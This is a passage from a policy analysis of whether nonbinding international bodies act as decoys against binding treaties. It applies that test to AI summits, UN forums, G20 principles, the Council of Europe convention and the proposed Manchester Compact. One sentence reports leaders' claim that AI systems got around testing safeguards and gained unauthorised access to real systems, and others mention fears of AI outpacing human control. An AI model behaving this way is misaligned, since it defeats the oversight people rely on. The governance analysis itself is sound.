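| Empty mandate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, until 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Veto | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Excuse | Yes, according to Dimitrov | No clear case | No clear case | Yes | No clear case | Yes |
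| Missed review | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | None scheduled |
| Falling demand | No clear fall | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Treaty parts, out of 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | At least 3 | 0 |
| Did founders want a decoy? | Some did | Weak evidence | The US perhaps did at first | Probably not | No evidence | Yes |
| Binding rule since? | No | 2015 | No | No | 1998 | 2003 |

Some of these scores are debatable. The autonomous weapons talks get a "yes" for excuse because the United States and Russia have argued for keeping the subject in Geneva, and so against negotiating elsewhere. The tobacco companies get a "yes" for veto because they wrote and ran their own code.

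### Which signs discriminate

An empty mandate is nearly useless for telling a decoy from a first step, though it is the feature critics notice first. Five of the six arrangements had one at some point. The voluntary chemicals procedure formally lacked the same three powers as the Forum on Forests, yet governments made it into a treaty within ten years.

A veto is no better as a sign of a decoy. The forest forum, one of the stronger candidates for a decoy, has voting rights in its founding text, while some demanding treaties run on consensus. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which allowed each country to inspect the other's sites and had a commission that settled disputes by consensus. A body with two members could hardly do otherwise, but the Rotterdam Convention has many members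 and also needs consensus to list a chemical. A veto makes it easier for an opponent to keep a body weak, but it doesn't show that anyone set the body up for that purpose, because governments routinely insist on consensus when they are unsure what they are committing to.

The sponsor sign matches the evidence on intention best, though partly for a circular reason. In the forest case, part of the evidence that the United States wanted a decoy was that it had offered a nonbinding arrangement in place of a treaty. The tobacco case is a better test because the companies' internal papers establish their motive independently. The sign can also mislead. The sponsor of the biological weapons meetings turned against them within a year, and governments that wanted inspections rescued them.

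Missed reviews distinguish subjects without a treaty from those with one, but this is close to true by definition. An honest effort that meets determined opposition will also miss its dates, so missed reviews don't prove that an institution is a decoy. They are still worth recording, because repeated postponement, whatever its cause, gives treaty supporters a reason to stop waiting.

A delegate who cites a body to turn down a specific proposal is using it as a decoy at that moment. This is a stronger sign than a weak text, which can result from exhaustion or caution, but it is better evidence of how governments use a body than of why they created it. The evidence of intention is stronger if the government that cites the body also proposed it, and if it cites it early. The tobacco companies met both conditions.

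Demand for binding rules did not clearly fall within five years in any of the six cases. This fits poorly with the theory of empty institutions, in which falling demand is the main mechanism. Few governments were asking for a forest treaty by 2026, but that was a quarter of a century later. A fall within five years would be an important sign, but it can't be relied on to appear.

Treaty parts, such as a definition or a checking method, set the chemicals procedure apart from everything else in the table. A government that wants nothing to happen has little reason to help develop them, because they make a treaty easier to write. Having staff is weaker evidence, since a small secretariat costs little and may only organise meetings. A low score doesn't rule out a later treaty. The Copenhagen accord scores zero, but a treaty followed six years later, after negotiations that added most of the missing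 detail.

Deciding what a treaty on a new subject would need also takes judgement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so even this fairly simple definition was unsettled. The paper proposed that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee a treaty, with authority to pause development. The institutes' staff and tests would then count as parts of the treaty. But the paper also quotes the British institute's warning that its tests could not yet certify a system as safe. The tests should get only partial credit if they cannot support the decision a treaty requires.

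### Whether soft law leads to hard law

The more often nonbinding instruments, or soft law, lead to binding rules, the less suspicious we should be of a weak body before checking any signs. Legal scholars have argued for decades about how often this happens, partly because hard and soft law differ by degree. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts a definition with three dimensions: whether a rule is obligatory, how precise it is, and whether a third party such as a court can interpret and apply it. A treaty can be soft on two of the three, as the Paris Agreement largely is.

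Abbott and Snidal are the best-known advocates of the hopeful view. Their *Pathways to international cooperation* (2009), as summarised by Shaffer and Pollack, sets out three routes to stronger cooperation. Governments can agree on a framework treaty and make it more precise later. They can start with a treaty among a few states and add members. Or they can start with a nonbinding instrument and turn it into law, as happened with hazardous chemicals. They can also combine these routes or follow them in sequence.

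Abbott and Snidal argue that governments often prefer soft law "on its own terms", and not as a step towards a treaty, because it is quicker to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty and is easier to revise when nobody knows much about the problem. Guzman and Meyer (2010) add in *International Soft Law* that states sometimes let an international institution develop the meaning of an existing rule because this avoids asking every state to consent to each change. Governments that want to cooperate more closely can therefore use a soft instrument to get around an obstructive government, rather than as a decoy.

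Shaffer and Pollack object that all this assumes governments broadly want the same thing. They argue that governments also use soft law against hard law. When the United States challenged European restrictions on genetically modified food at the World Trade Organization, the EU promoted nonbinding principles more favorable to its position in the UN body that sets food standards, hoping to influence how trade judges read the rules. Weaker states have done the same. In April 2001 the UN Commission on Human Rights passed a resolution on access to AIDS medicines while the United States was pursuing a trade case against Brazil over drug patents. The United States dropped the case that June, partly under pressure from campaigners. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) later studied two security questions, one of them humanitarian intervention, and found that soft-law statements had undermined long-standing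 binding norms.

Most of this evidence concerns soft law that weakens an existing treaty, whereas a decoy is supposed to prevent a new one. The closest support comes from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, quoted by Shaffer and Pollack, who suggested that governments could satisfy interest groups by acting in a weak forum while "diverting attention and resources from potentially effective treaty-making efforts" in a stronger one. This is almost exactly the mechanism Dimitrov describes, but in a different field of law. Helfer wrote that this "might" serve rich countries' interests, and did not show that it had stopped a particular treaty.

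A single text can also work against one treaty and be a first step towards another. In 2001 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a nonbinding declaration on cultural diversity, which the EU and others wanted partly as a defence against trade law. Four years later the same effort produced a binding convention. Whether soft law helps or hinders "hard law" therefore depends on which treaty is meant.

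Shaffer and Pollack expect soft law to support hard law where powerful states have few disagreements, but to be used against hard law where those states disagree about how to divide the benefits and burdens and can choose among several overlapping institutions. The cases fit these predictions fairly well. Exporting countries had little to lose from the chemicals procedure, while the forest talks involved many disputes about money and timber markets.

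This also weakens the chemicals case as evidence that voluntary codes work as first steps. When powerful states broadly agree, a treaty is more likely to follow a voluntary code, but it would also be more likely without one.

### The known decoys were picked because they looked like decoys

We can tell whether a sign distinguishes decoys from other weak bodies only if we know how often it appears in each group. Research on decoys shows at best how often it appears among decoys, because Dimitrov studied only institutions that he classed as empty.

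The six cases in the table are not a random sample either. Some are well known because campaigners and scholars suspected obstruction, and the chemicals procedure is well known because it led to a treaty. Hundreds of dull committees and forgotten codes barely appear in this literature. First steps may be especially easy to miss because a treaty replaces the successful ones, while unsuccessful bodies can keep meeting for decades.

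Choosing cases by subject also leaves gaps. Wasil and colleagues drew lessons for AI by comparing five arrangements that governments had set up on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports of sensitive technology. This is a sensible way to learn how inspections work, but it offers little evidence about subjects on which governments never reached an agreement.

A better method would start from a full list. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) takes this approach to a related question. It builds a historical dataset of ambitious goals with little legal force in international environmental agreements, and uses it as a benchmark for the Paris goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. To study weak institutions in the same way, someone could list every nonbinding body created in a given period and have researchers score each from documents written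 in its first five years. Ideally the researchers would not know what happened next, because someone who knows that no forest treaty followed, for example, will find the five-year clause of 2000 more suspicious than it may have seemed at the time.

### Likelihood ratios: an illustrative example

Likelihood ratios can show how the signs should combine, even without reliable figures. A sign's likelihood ratio is the share of decoys that have it divided by the share of other weak bodies that have it. A sign with a ratio near 1 is uninformative, however suspicious it looks. The percentages below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

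| Sign | Share of decoys | Share of other weak bodies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Empty mandate | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Excuse | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Two or more treaty parts | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |

If one weak body in four is a decoy, the odds that a particular weak body is a decoy are 1 to 3, or 0.33, before we check any signs. We then multiply the odds by the ratio for each sign we find. For a body with a veto and an empty mandate, the odds are 0.33 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 0.6, which is a probability of about 38 per cent. Together, these two features raise the probability by only 13 percentage points, although critics often treat them as damning.

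If an opponent then cites the body to refuse a treaty proposal, the odds rise to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, a probability of about 71 per cent. If the body has also produced two treaty parts, the odds fall to 0.8, a probability of about 44 per cent.

The absence of a sign is evidence too. If nobody has ever used the body as an excuse, the ratio is 40 per cent divided by 85 per cent, or 0.47. The body with a veto and an empty mandate then has a 22 per cent chance of being a decoy, slightly below the starting estimate. This calculation is valid only if someone has proposed binding rules in the meantime, because otherwise opponents had no need for an excuse.

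Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the signs are independent, and they are not. One determined opponent can insist on a veto, use it to strip the mandate and later block every review, so counting those as three separate clues would overstate the evidence. Suppose that among bodies with a veto, 95 per cent of decoys and 90 per cent of the others have an empty mandate. The ratio for an empty mandate is then about 1.06 instead of 1.5. The body with both a veto and an empty mandate has a 30 per cent chance of being a decoy, and an excuse raises that to 63 per cent instead of 71.

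The starting estimate matters as much as the signs. Shaffer and Pollack's argument is a reason to start above one in four when powerful states are in deep conflict, and below it when they are not. If the estimate is already higher because of the conflict, those states' demand for a veto should not raise it again, since the conflict explains the demand.

### How much a decoy costs

A body can be a decoy and do no harm, like the tobacco companies' standards. To judge harm, we need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would probably have happened without the body:

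Loss = chance of a treaty without the body − chance of a treaty with it

Both chances must be for the same treaty by the same deadline. If a treaty would have a 50 per cent chance without the body and has a 35 per cent chance with it, the loss is 15 percentage points. If the body makes a treaty more likely, as the chemicals procedure may have done, the loss is negative.

A body can't lower the chance of a treaty by more than that chance would have been without it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a global forest treaty had a 5 per cent chance in 2000. A decoy that ruled out a treaty entirely would have lowered the chance by five percentage points, and one that left a 3 per cent chance would have lowered it by two. This is why the forest forum and the early annual meetings on biological weapons probably did little harm, whatever their founders wanted.

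The estimated loss depends heavily on which treaty is meant. For the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the loss is close to zero if the treaty has to include Russia and the United States, but it could be real for a treaty among willing states. Measuring the loss at a distant date can hide it. If the treaty arrives in 2032 instead of 2027, the loss measured at 2035 is zero, although armies will have had five more years without the rule.

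The measure also treats all treaties as equally good. Suppose a weak accord raises the chance of a treaty from 50 to 80 per cent, but the treaty it leads to does only half as much good as the one that would have come without it. The expected benefit falls from 50 to 40 per cent of what the stronger treaty would deliver, yet the formula gives a loss of minus 30 points, which looks like a gain. Critics could object to the Copenhagen accord on these grounds, though they would need to show that a stronger treaty was available.

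A near-zero chance of a treaty can rise after an election, a disaster or a change of mind in one government. A body that did no harm in its first year may then do some, if governments use it to let the opportunity pass. The time to estimate that loss again is when the body's mandate expires, which is also when treaty supporters are best placed to refuse renewal.

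## AI summits and intergovernmental forums, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, governments held four AI summits, set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI at the UN, and agreed on technology principles in the G20. China proposed a separate world organisation for AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened an AI treaty for signature.

Only the treaty is binding, and it leaves out much of what worries people about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The other forums have almost no powers, but that is weak evidence that anyone wanted a decoy, because the voluntary chemicals procedure had no formal powers either and became a treaty. Better evidence comes from who proposed each forum and whether opponents of binding rules have used it to refuse such rules.

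### Four summits, each with its own agenda

The UK held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that it would produce no international regulatory framework but could be an important first step. The summit produced no such framework. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the chair's statement, published by the UK government, participants considered misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks but took on no duty to reduce them.

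The summits have no charter, fixed membership or budget. Each host chooses the subject and the guests, so a promise made at one summit is followed up at the next only if the new host cares about it. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out when an AI model's risks would count as severe, and they wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in France. An agreed threshold would have helped anyone drafting a treaty. But the French organisers preferred other subjects, and the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 contained no thresholds.

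About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement. The United States and the UK refused for nearly opposite reasons, which shows that a government may reject a weak text because it wants a weaker one or a stronger one. The American vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not address hard questions about national security.

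The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026 and drew 300,000 people. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by participants from the American think tank Brookings, describes it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The summit was mainly about spreading the use of AI, especially in developing countries. The New Delhi Declaration presents safety as a condition for wider use: "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust".

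The New Delhi Declaration's operative wording is weak even for a summit text. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public broadcaster News On AIR, reports that governments took note of a charter on access to AI resources as a "voluntary and non-binding framework", and of a "voluntary and collaborative platform" for exchanging lessons. They also recognised "Voluntary Guiding Principles" on resilient and efficient AI. The 2009 climate conference had also only "taken note" of the Copenhagen accord, but in New Delhi governments used the phrase for documents that were already voluntary.

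News On AIR reported 88 signatories on 21 February and Brookings reported 91 on 12 March, so a few more probably signed after the summit. Brookings wrote that the United States "joined 91" others, which could also mean 92 in total. The best figure is 91, but it includes international organisations such as the EU, so the number of countries is lower.

The most durable product of the summit series is the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads it, presented a new edition in New Delhi. It covers how to test models for dangerous capabilities and reports that many of these tests are immature. Negotiators could use the report, but it does not give them an agreed definition or a method of inspection.

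Over three years, the summits' focus moved from the dangers of frontier AI to its economic benefits. The hosts' interests are enough to explain the change, because France wanted investment and India wanted wider access to the technology. The change would have suited a government that wanted to avoid rules, but there is no sign that one arranged it. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and could change the focus again.

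### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts write reports meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither deals with military uses of AI, and neither can adopt rules.

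The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants called for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance and a move from abstract ethics to practical measures, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a global governance mechanism and spoke of a "future agreement", so he, at least, did not regard the Dialogue as the final answer. The panel presented a preliminary report that its members had completed in three months. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported on the opening day that they had warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with what AI could do.

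Coverage by Xinhua, China's state news agency, emphasises the gap between rich and poor countries, a theme that China favours. The gap is also a practical obstacle to a treaty, because governments that can't test a model themselves would have to trust somebody else's inspection of it. Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that developing countries generally lack the capacity to assess the technology, audit its safety and write standards, according to 王 and 陈 (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, also for Xinhua.

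At best, the Dialogue, like the High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development, might steer organisations that already have similar goals. Unlike the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the Dialogue was created by the General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Assembly could therefore start treaty negotiations on AI, as it did on cybercrime, without waiting for the Dialogue to agree.

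The Dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs are then supposed to look for common understandings among governments on priorities for governing AI, as a contribution to a wider UN review of digital policy. This will be the first session that could produce more than a record of what people said.

The United States has not treated these bodies as a convenient alternative to regulation. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel is not allowed to prescribe anything, so it would have been a very safe decoy for a government that wanted one.

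### The G20's Carolina principles

The United States used its 2026 G20 presidency to argue against new AI bodies of any kind. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official announced this position before technology ministers met in North Carolina on 1 September. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

The next day the ministers agreed by consensus on the Carolina principles for emerging technology. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the principles encourage governments to fund basic research, help companies bring discoveries to market and promote "trusted adoption". Under the principles, governments should use existing sector-specific rules where appropriate and write new ones only for "novel considerations".

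This last principle could affect a later debate about binding rules. Stan points out that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but that national governments cite its language when they act at home. An opponent of an AI treaty could argue that the world's largest economies have already agreed to rely on existing regulators. That argument would use soft law against hard law, which Shaffer and Pollack expect when powerful states disagree.

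But the principles would not give such an opponent a very good argument. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, illustrated them with delivery drones, which needed new rules because nobody had designed aviation law for large fleets of them. A treaty supporter could argue that AI systems that help build their successors also need new rules, because nobody designed existing law for them.

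The Carolina principles also make a poor decoy because they are openly about growth, and nothing in them would reassure campaigners who want AI controlled. The tobacco companies' standards at least contained limits on advertising.

### China's proposed organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the United States published a plan for winning the AI race. China suggested basing the organization in Shanghai. Its stated aims were to share the benefits of AI, help developing countries and coordinate national rules and standards.

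None of those aims requires power over a government or a company. As in the forest case, a body with an ambitious name and a cooperative purpose could have an empty mandate, do modest but useful work, or be an attempt to win influence over technical standards. The last seems at least as likely as an attempt to avoid a treaty, because China had no obvious need of a decoy in 2025, when the United States was publicly refusing binding rules.

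The organisation could still make a treaty harder to reach if it leads governments to choose between a Chinese forum and an American-led one. This harm would result from rivalry, and could occur even if both countries were sincere about their own forums.

### A binding convention with wide exemptions

Governments have negotiated one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the UK, Israel and the EU were among the ten that signed on the first day. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. A country that has signed but not ratified it does not yet have to carry it out.

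This institution is not empty, because it places obligations on its members. They must make sure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, and must give people a way to complain when an AI system seriously affects those rights. They must also assess risks before and during use, consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, and report to a conference of the parties on what they have done.

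The exemptions are large, however:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- A government need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law.
- For private companies, each government may choose between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures".
- The convention generally does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

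The exemption for research matters most for frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A company could run a dangerous model inside its own laboratory for months before the convention's main duties applied to it. The negotiators were mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and democracy, for which it makes sense to regulate systems in use.

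The early summits did not stop governments from making binding AI law, since negotiators completed the convention between Bletchley and Seoul. This is only mild evidence against the decoy theory, because the talks had begun before the first summit and dealt with a different problem. The convention itself does not seem to have made a frontier AI treaty look unnecessary. The campaign for stronger rules grew after the convention opened for signature, and no government seems to have argued that it already covers frontier AI.

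### Demand for stronger rules in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway, Finland and other countries published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The version published by Finland's president has signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day there were signatories from 21 countries, but none from the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or India, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

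The signatories want "mandatory pre-deployment testing", independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

The Call goes well beyond anything governments agreed at the summits, though it doesn't demand a treaty. The leaders addressed the passage on mandatory testing to companies, which cannot impose legal requirements on one another. The phrase "explore creating" resembles the forest clause of 2000. The Call is better evidence that leaders want some form of international control than that they are ready to negotiate it.

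Nine governments and nine companies signed another text in Paris on 9 November, reproduced in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of test methods and results. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", a stage the Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out.

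The Paris signatories were more specific than the September leaders about testing and much less ambitious about institutions. They cited the September call as groundwork but did not repeat its proposal for a new body to verify compliance. They committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but saw value only in "exploring" whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Five of the nine governments had signed both texts. They may have accepted weaker language to bring in France, Japan, the UK and the companies, as is common in diplomacy.

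### Scoring the forums

The table applies the seven signs to the three nonbinding arrangements that were complete enough to score in early December 2026.

| | AI summits | UN panel and Dialogue | G20 Carolina principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Empty mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Veto | No | No | By custom |
| Excuse | No known case | No known case | No known case |
| Missed review | None scheduled | None yet | None scheduled |
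| Falling demand | No, but too early | No, but too early | No, but too early |
| Treaty parts, out of 4 | 0 | 1 at most | 0 |

It is unclear how to classify the summits' sponsor. The British government of 2023 was reluctant to regulate AI at home, but it had not opposed an international treaty, and nobody was negotiating one at the time. The summits score zero for treaty parts because they lack thresholds, which would have counted as a treaty part. The UN arrangement may score one point for its staff, although they mostly organise meetings.

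Neither the summits nor the Dialogue gives a treaty opponent a veto, so they are less useful to an opponent than the Geneva weapons talks. A government that dislikes a summit text can decline to sign it, and in Paris in 2025 the others went ahead without the United States. Because governments can opt out, the hosts can either accept fewer signatures or weaken the wording, which makes the signatures a poor measure of agreement.

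The strongest evidence for the decoy reading comes from New Delhi, where the United States signed the declaration while Kratsios repeated in his speech that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. It was willing to endorse a text as long as it was voluntary, as one would expect from a government that uses soft law to avoid hard law.

Brookings interprets the signature more generously, as a sign that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation. A third explanation is that American officials had come to New Delhi to promote exports of American chips, cloud services and models, and refusing to sign the host's declaration would have hurt that effort. The signature fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one of them.

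The American record elsewhere is evidence against a decoy, because the United States has openly opposed these efforts and left other governments in little doubt about its position. The same administration refused to sign the Paris statement, voted against the UN panel and asked the G20 to create no new bodies. The United States offered a powerless forum in place of a forest treaty in 2000, but in 2026 it opposed even powerless forums, perhaps because it feared they would later acquire powers.

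No government appears to have cited an AI summit, the UN Dialogue or the Carolina principles as a reason to reject treaty talks. This is weak evidence that none of them serves as a decoy, because opponents have seldom needed an excuse. No group of governments made a prominent proposal for an international body to verify compliance until September 2026, less than three months ago, and a government that rejects global governance on principle can oppose such a body without pointing to an alternative.

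The forums probably did little to prevent an AI treaty before the autumn of 2026. A treaty on frontier AI would have needed both China and the United States, where the leading companies are. It is hard to find a time since 2023 when both were willing. The summits may even have helped slightly, by getting the two countries to sign a shared description of the risks at Bletchley. A narrower treaty among willing states had a better chance, but no group of governments tried to negotiate one.

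The estimate could change quickly. More leaders now want international control, and some want a new institution, so a weak body created in 2027 could displace more support for real control than the Bletchley summit could in 2023. Britain has proposed the most likely candidate for such a body.

### The Manchester Compact as a live test

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, said in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a global AI agreement. He presented the country as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave the agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and four "guardrails". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

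- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham based the proposal on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The government particularly fears that AI will soon improve itself with little or no human involvement.

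Nothing in the announcement suggests that the Compact would bind anyone. The Prime Minister's Office wants nations to "rally behind a core principle" but mentions no treaty, penalties or body to check compliance. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards, but in October it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hoped that best practice developed with the companies could later inform formal standards.

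A nonbinding G20 text can lead to law. In 2013 the G20's leaders endorsed a plan against tax avoidance by multinational companies and gave most of the work to the OECD. Governments completed a binding tax convention three years later. The 2013 plan had named tasks, deadlines and an organisation with the staff to carry them out, while the Manchester Compact so far has only a place, a date and four aims.

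Most of the Compact's content is not new either. The UK had promised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation in more detail in Paris three weeks earlier. The Compact would mainly add signatories. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed the Paris text. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for Chatham House, that Britain's plan needs the support of the United States and China.

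That creates a problem, because the G20 works by consensus. If the Compact needs American agreement, the United States can ask Britain to remove anything that resembles verification. Burnham would then have to choose between a broad text that promises little and a stronger one without the country that matters most. Host governments tend to choose the broad text. If the experiments on companies' voluntary programmes are a guide, people may find a weak text that every large economy supports more reassuring than a strong one that a few do not support.

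Britain's wish to keep the United States involved may also explain why it had not signed the September call by the day after its publication. A neutral mediator has some reason not to take a side early, but no British statement confirms this motive.

Burnham's critics at home worry more about what Britain will do in the meantime. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties proportionate to each system's risks and stronger independent oversight. The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, MPs asked Burnham about a dedicated AI bill, and he indicated that common international principles should come first. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

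There are decent reasons for this order. Most leading AI companies are American, so a British law could not control how they train their models abroad. Companies that operate in several countries would also find it easier to follow national laws based on common principles. Meanwhile, businesses that use AI must still follow laws on data protection, equality and consumer rights. A separate cyber security bill would let ministers add some requirements, though Burnham accepted that it does not fully address the problem.

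But Britain can pursue both a bill and an agreement. The EU already has an AI law, and the president of its Commission still signed the September call. One leading developer, Google DeepMind, is based in London and subject to British law. National advertising bans helped the tobacco negotiators. If every government waits for international principles before legislating, negotiators will have much less experience to learn from.

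Waiting also weakens what Britain has already promised. The signatories of the Paris Declaration committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Britain's existing regulators can act on privacy or consumer harm, but none has a general power to make a developer meet safety standards while it trains a frontier model. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to do this but lacks the authority.

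This is the closest any government has come to using a nonbinding AI arrangement as a reason to put off binding rules. It doesn't quite meet the test for an excuse, because the test concerns international rules and their opponents, whereas Burnham has postponed a national law and is not known to oppose a treaty. He also told MPs that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit of November 2027 to act. If he introduces a bill before then, it will look unfair to accuse him of delay. If the Compact is delayed or turns out weak and ministers still say that Britain must wait for international agreement, it will have become an excuse, though he probably never meant it as one.

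The Compact would be more like the chemicals procedure if its wording included a date for treaty talks, a common format for incident reports or an agreed capability threshold. It would be more like the forest resolution if it promised to review progress at a later summit but required nothing if no progress had been made.

Other leaders may first react within days. The G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), and Britain has promised to publish its proposed standards before then. The United States, which has publicly objected to new AI bodies, will chair the meeting, and the Carolina principles have already been agreed.

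## AI codes of conduct, company commitments and the network of AI institutes

AI companies have already promised much of what Britain wants in the Manchester Compact. They can use a G7 code of conduct to report how they manage risks, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 a group of them agreed to set limits on the risks they would accept. Government AI institutes have also practised testing the same models together. All of this was voluntary at first, but lawmakers in the EU and California have since made some of the companies' promises compulsory.

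### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's reports

In 2023 the G7 governments wrote a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, in talks they called the Hiroshima AI Process. In 2024 they asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the code's "voluntary application", according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

The OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025. Organisations answer a questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their information and authenticate content (CADE, *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*). The OECD publishes the answers on its website.

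By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, since some reported in both rounds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have taken part, but Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have not. When the OECD (2026) launched a new version of the questionnaire in May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. The French developer Mistral was one of them, but its report had not appeared six months later.

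Many of the organisations that did report have little to do with frontier AI. A preparatory school in South Korea reported in both rounds, and the Paris transport operator RATP joined in 2026. To widen participation, the OECD simplified the questionnaire for small firms and wrote separate questions for companies that only use other people's models. Yasushi Masaki, a deputy secretary-general of the OECD, told IT-Online that sharing practices would "contribute to the adoption of AI". That is a reasonable aim, but it is different from controlling the most dangerous models. As with companies' environmental programmes, a growing list of participants could reassure officials more than it should.

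The reports may still be useful to other developers. The OECD analysed the first round and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* reprints the announcement). But the analysis depends on what the organisations chose to write. The OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" their answers, and it warns that listing an organisation does not certify that it follows the code.

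Reporting is voluntary for companies, and the scheme has no penalty for ignoring the code. Any organisation may take part, so there is no list of those that should have reported.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Zhipu of China (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. The central idea, that companies publish policies for managing severe risks, came from a 2023 proposal by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

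AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments, in which each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. It would also explain how the company would check whether a model had reached a threshold and what it would do if one had. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

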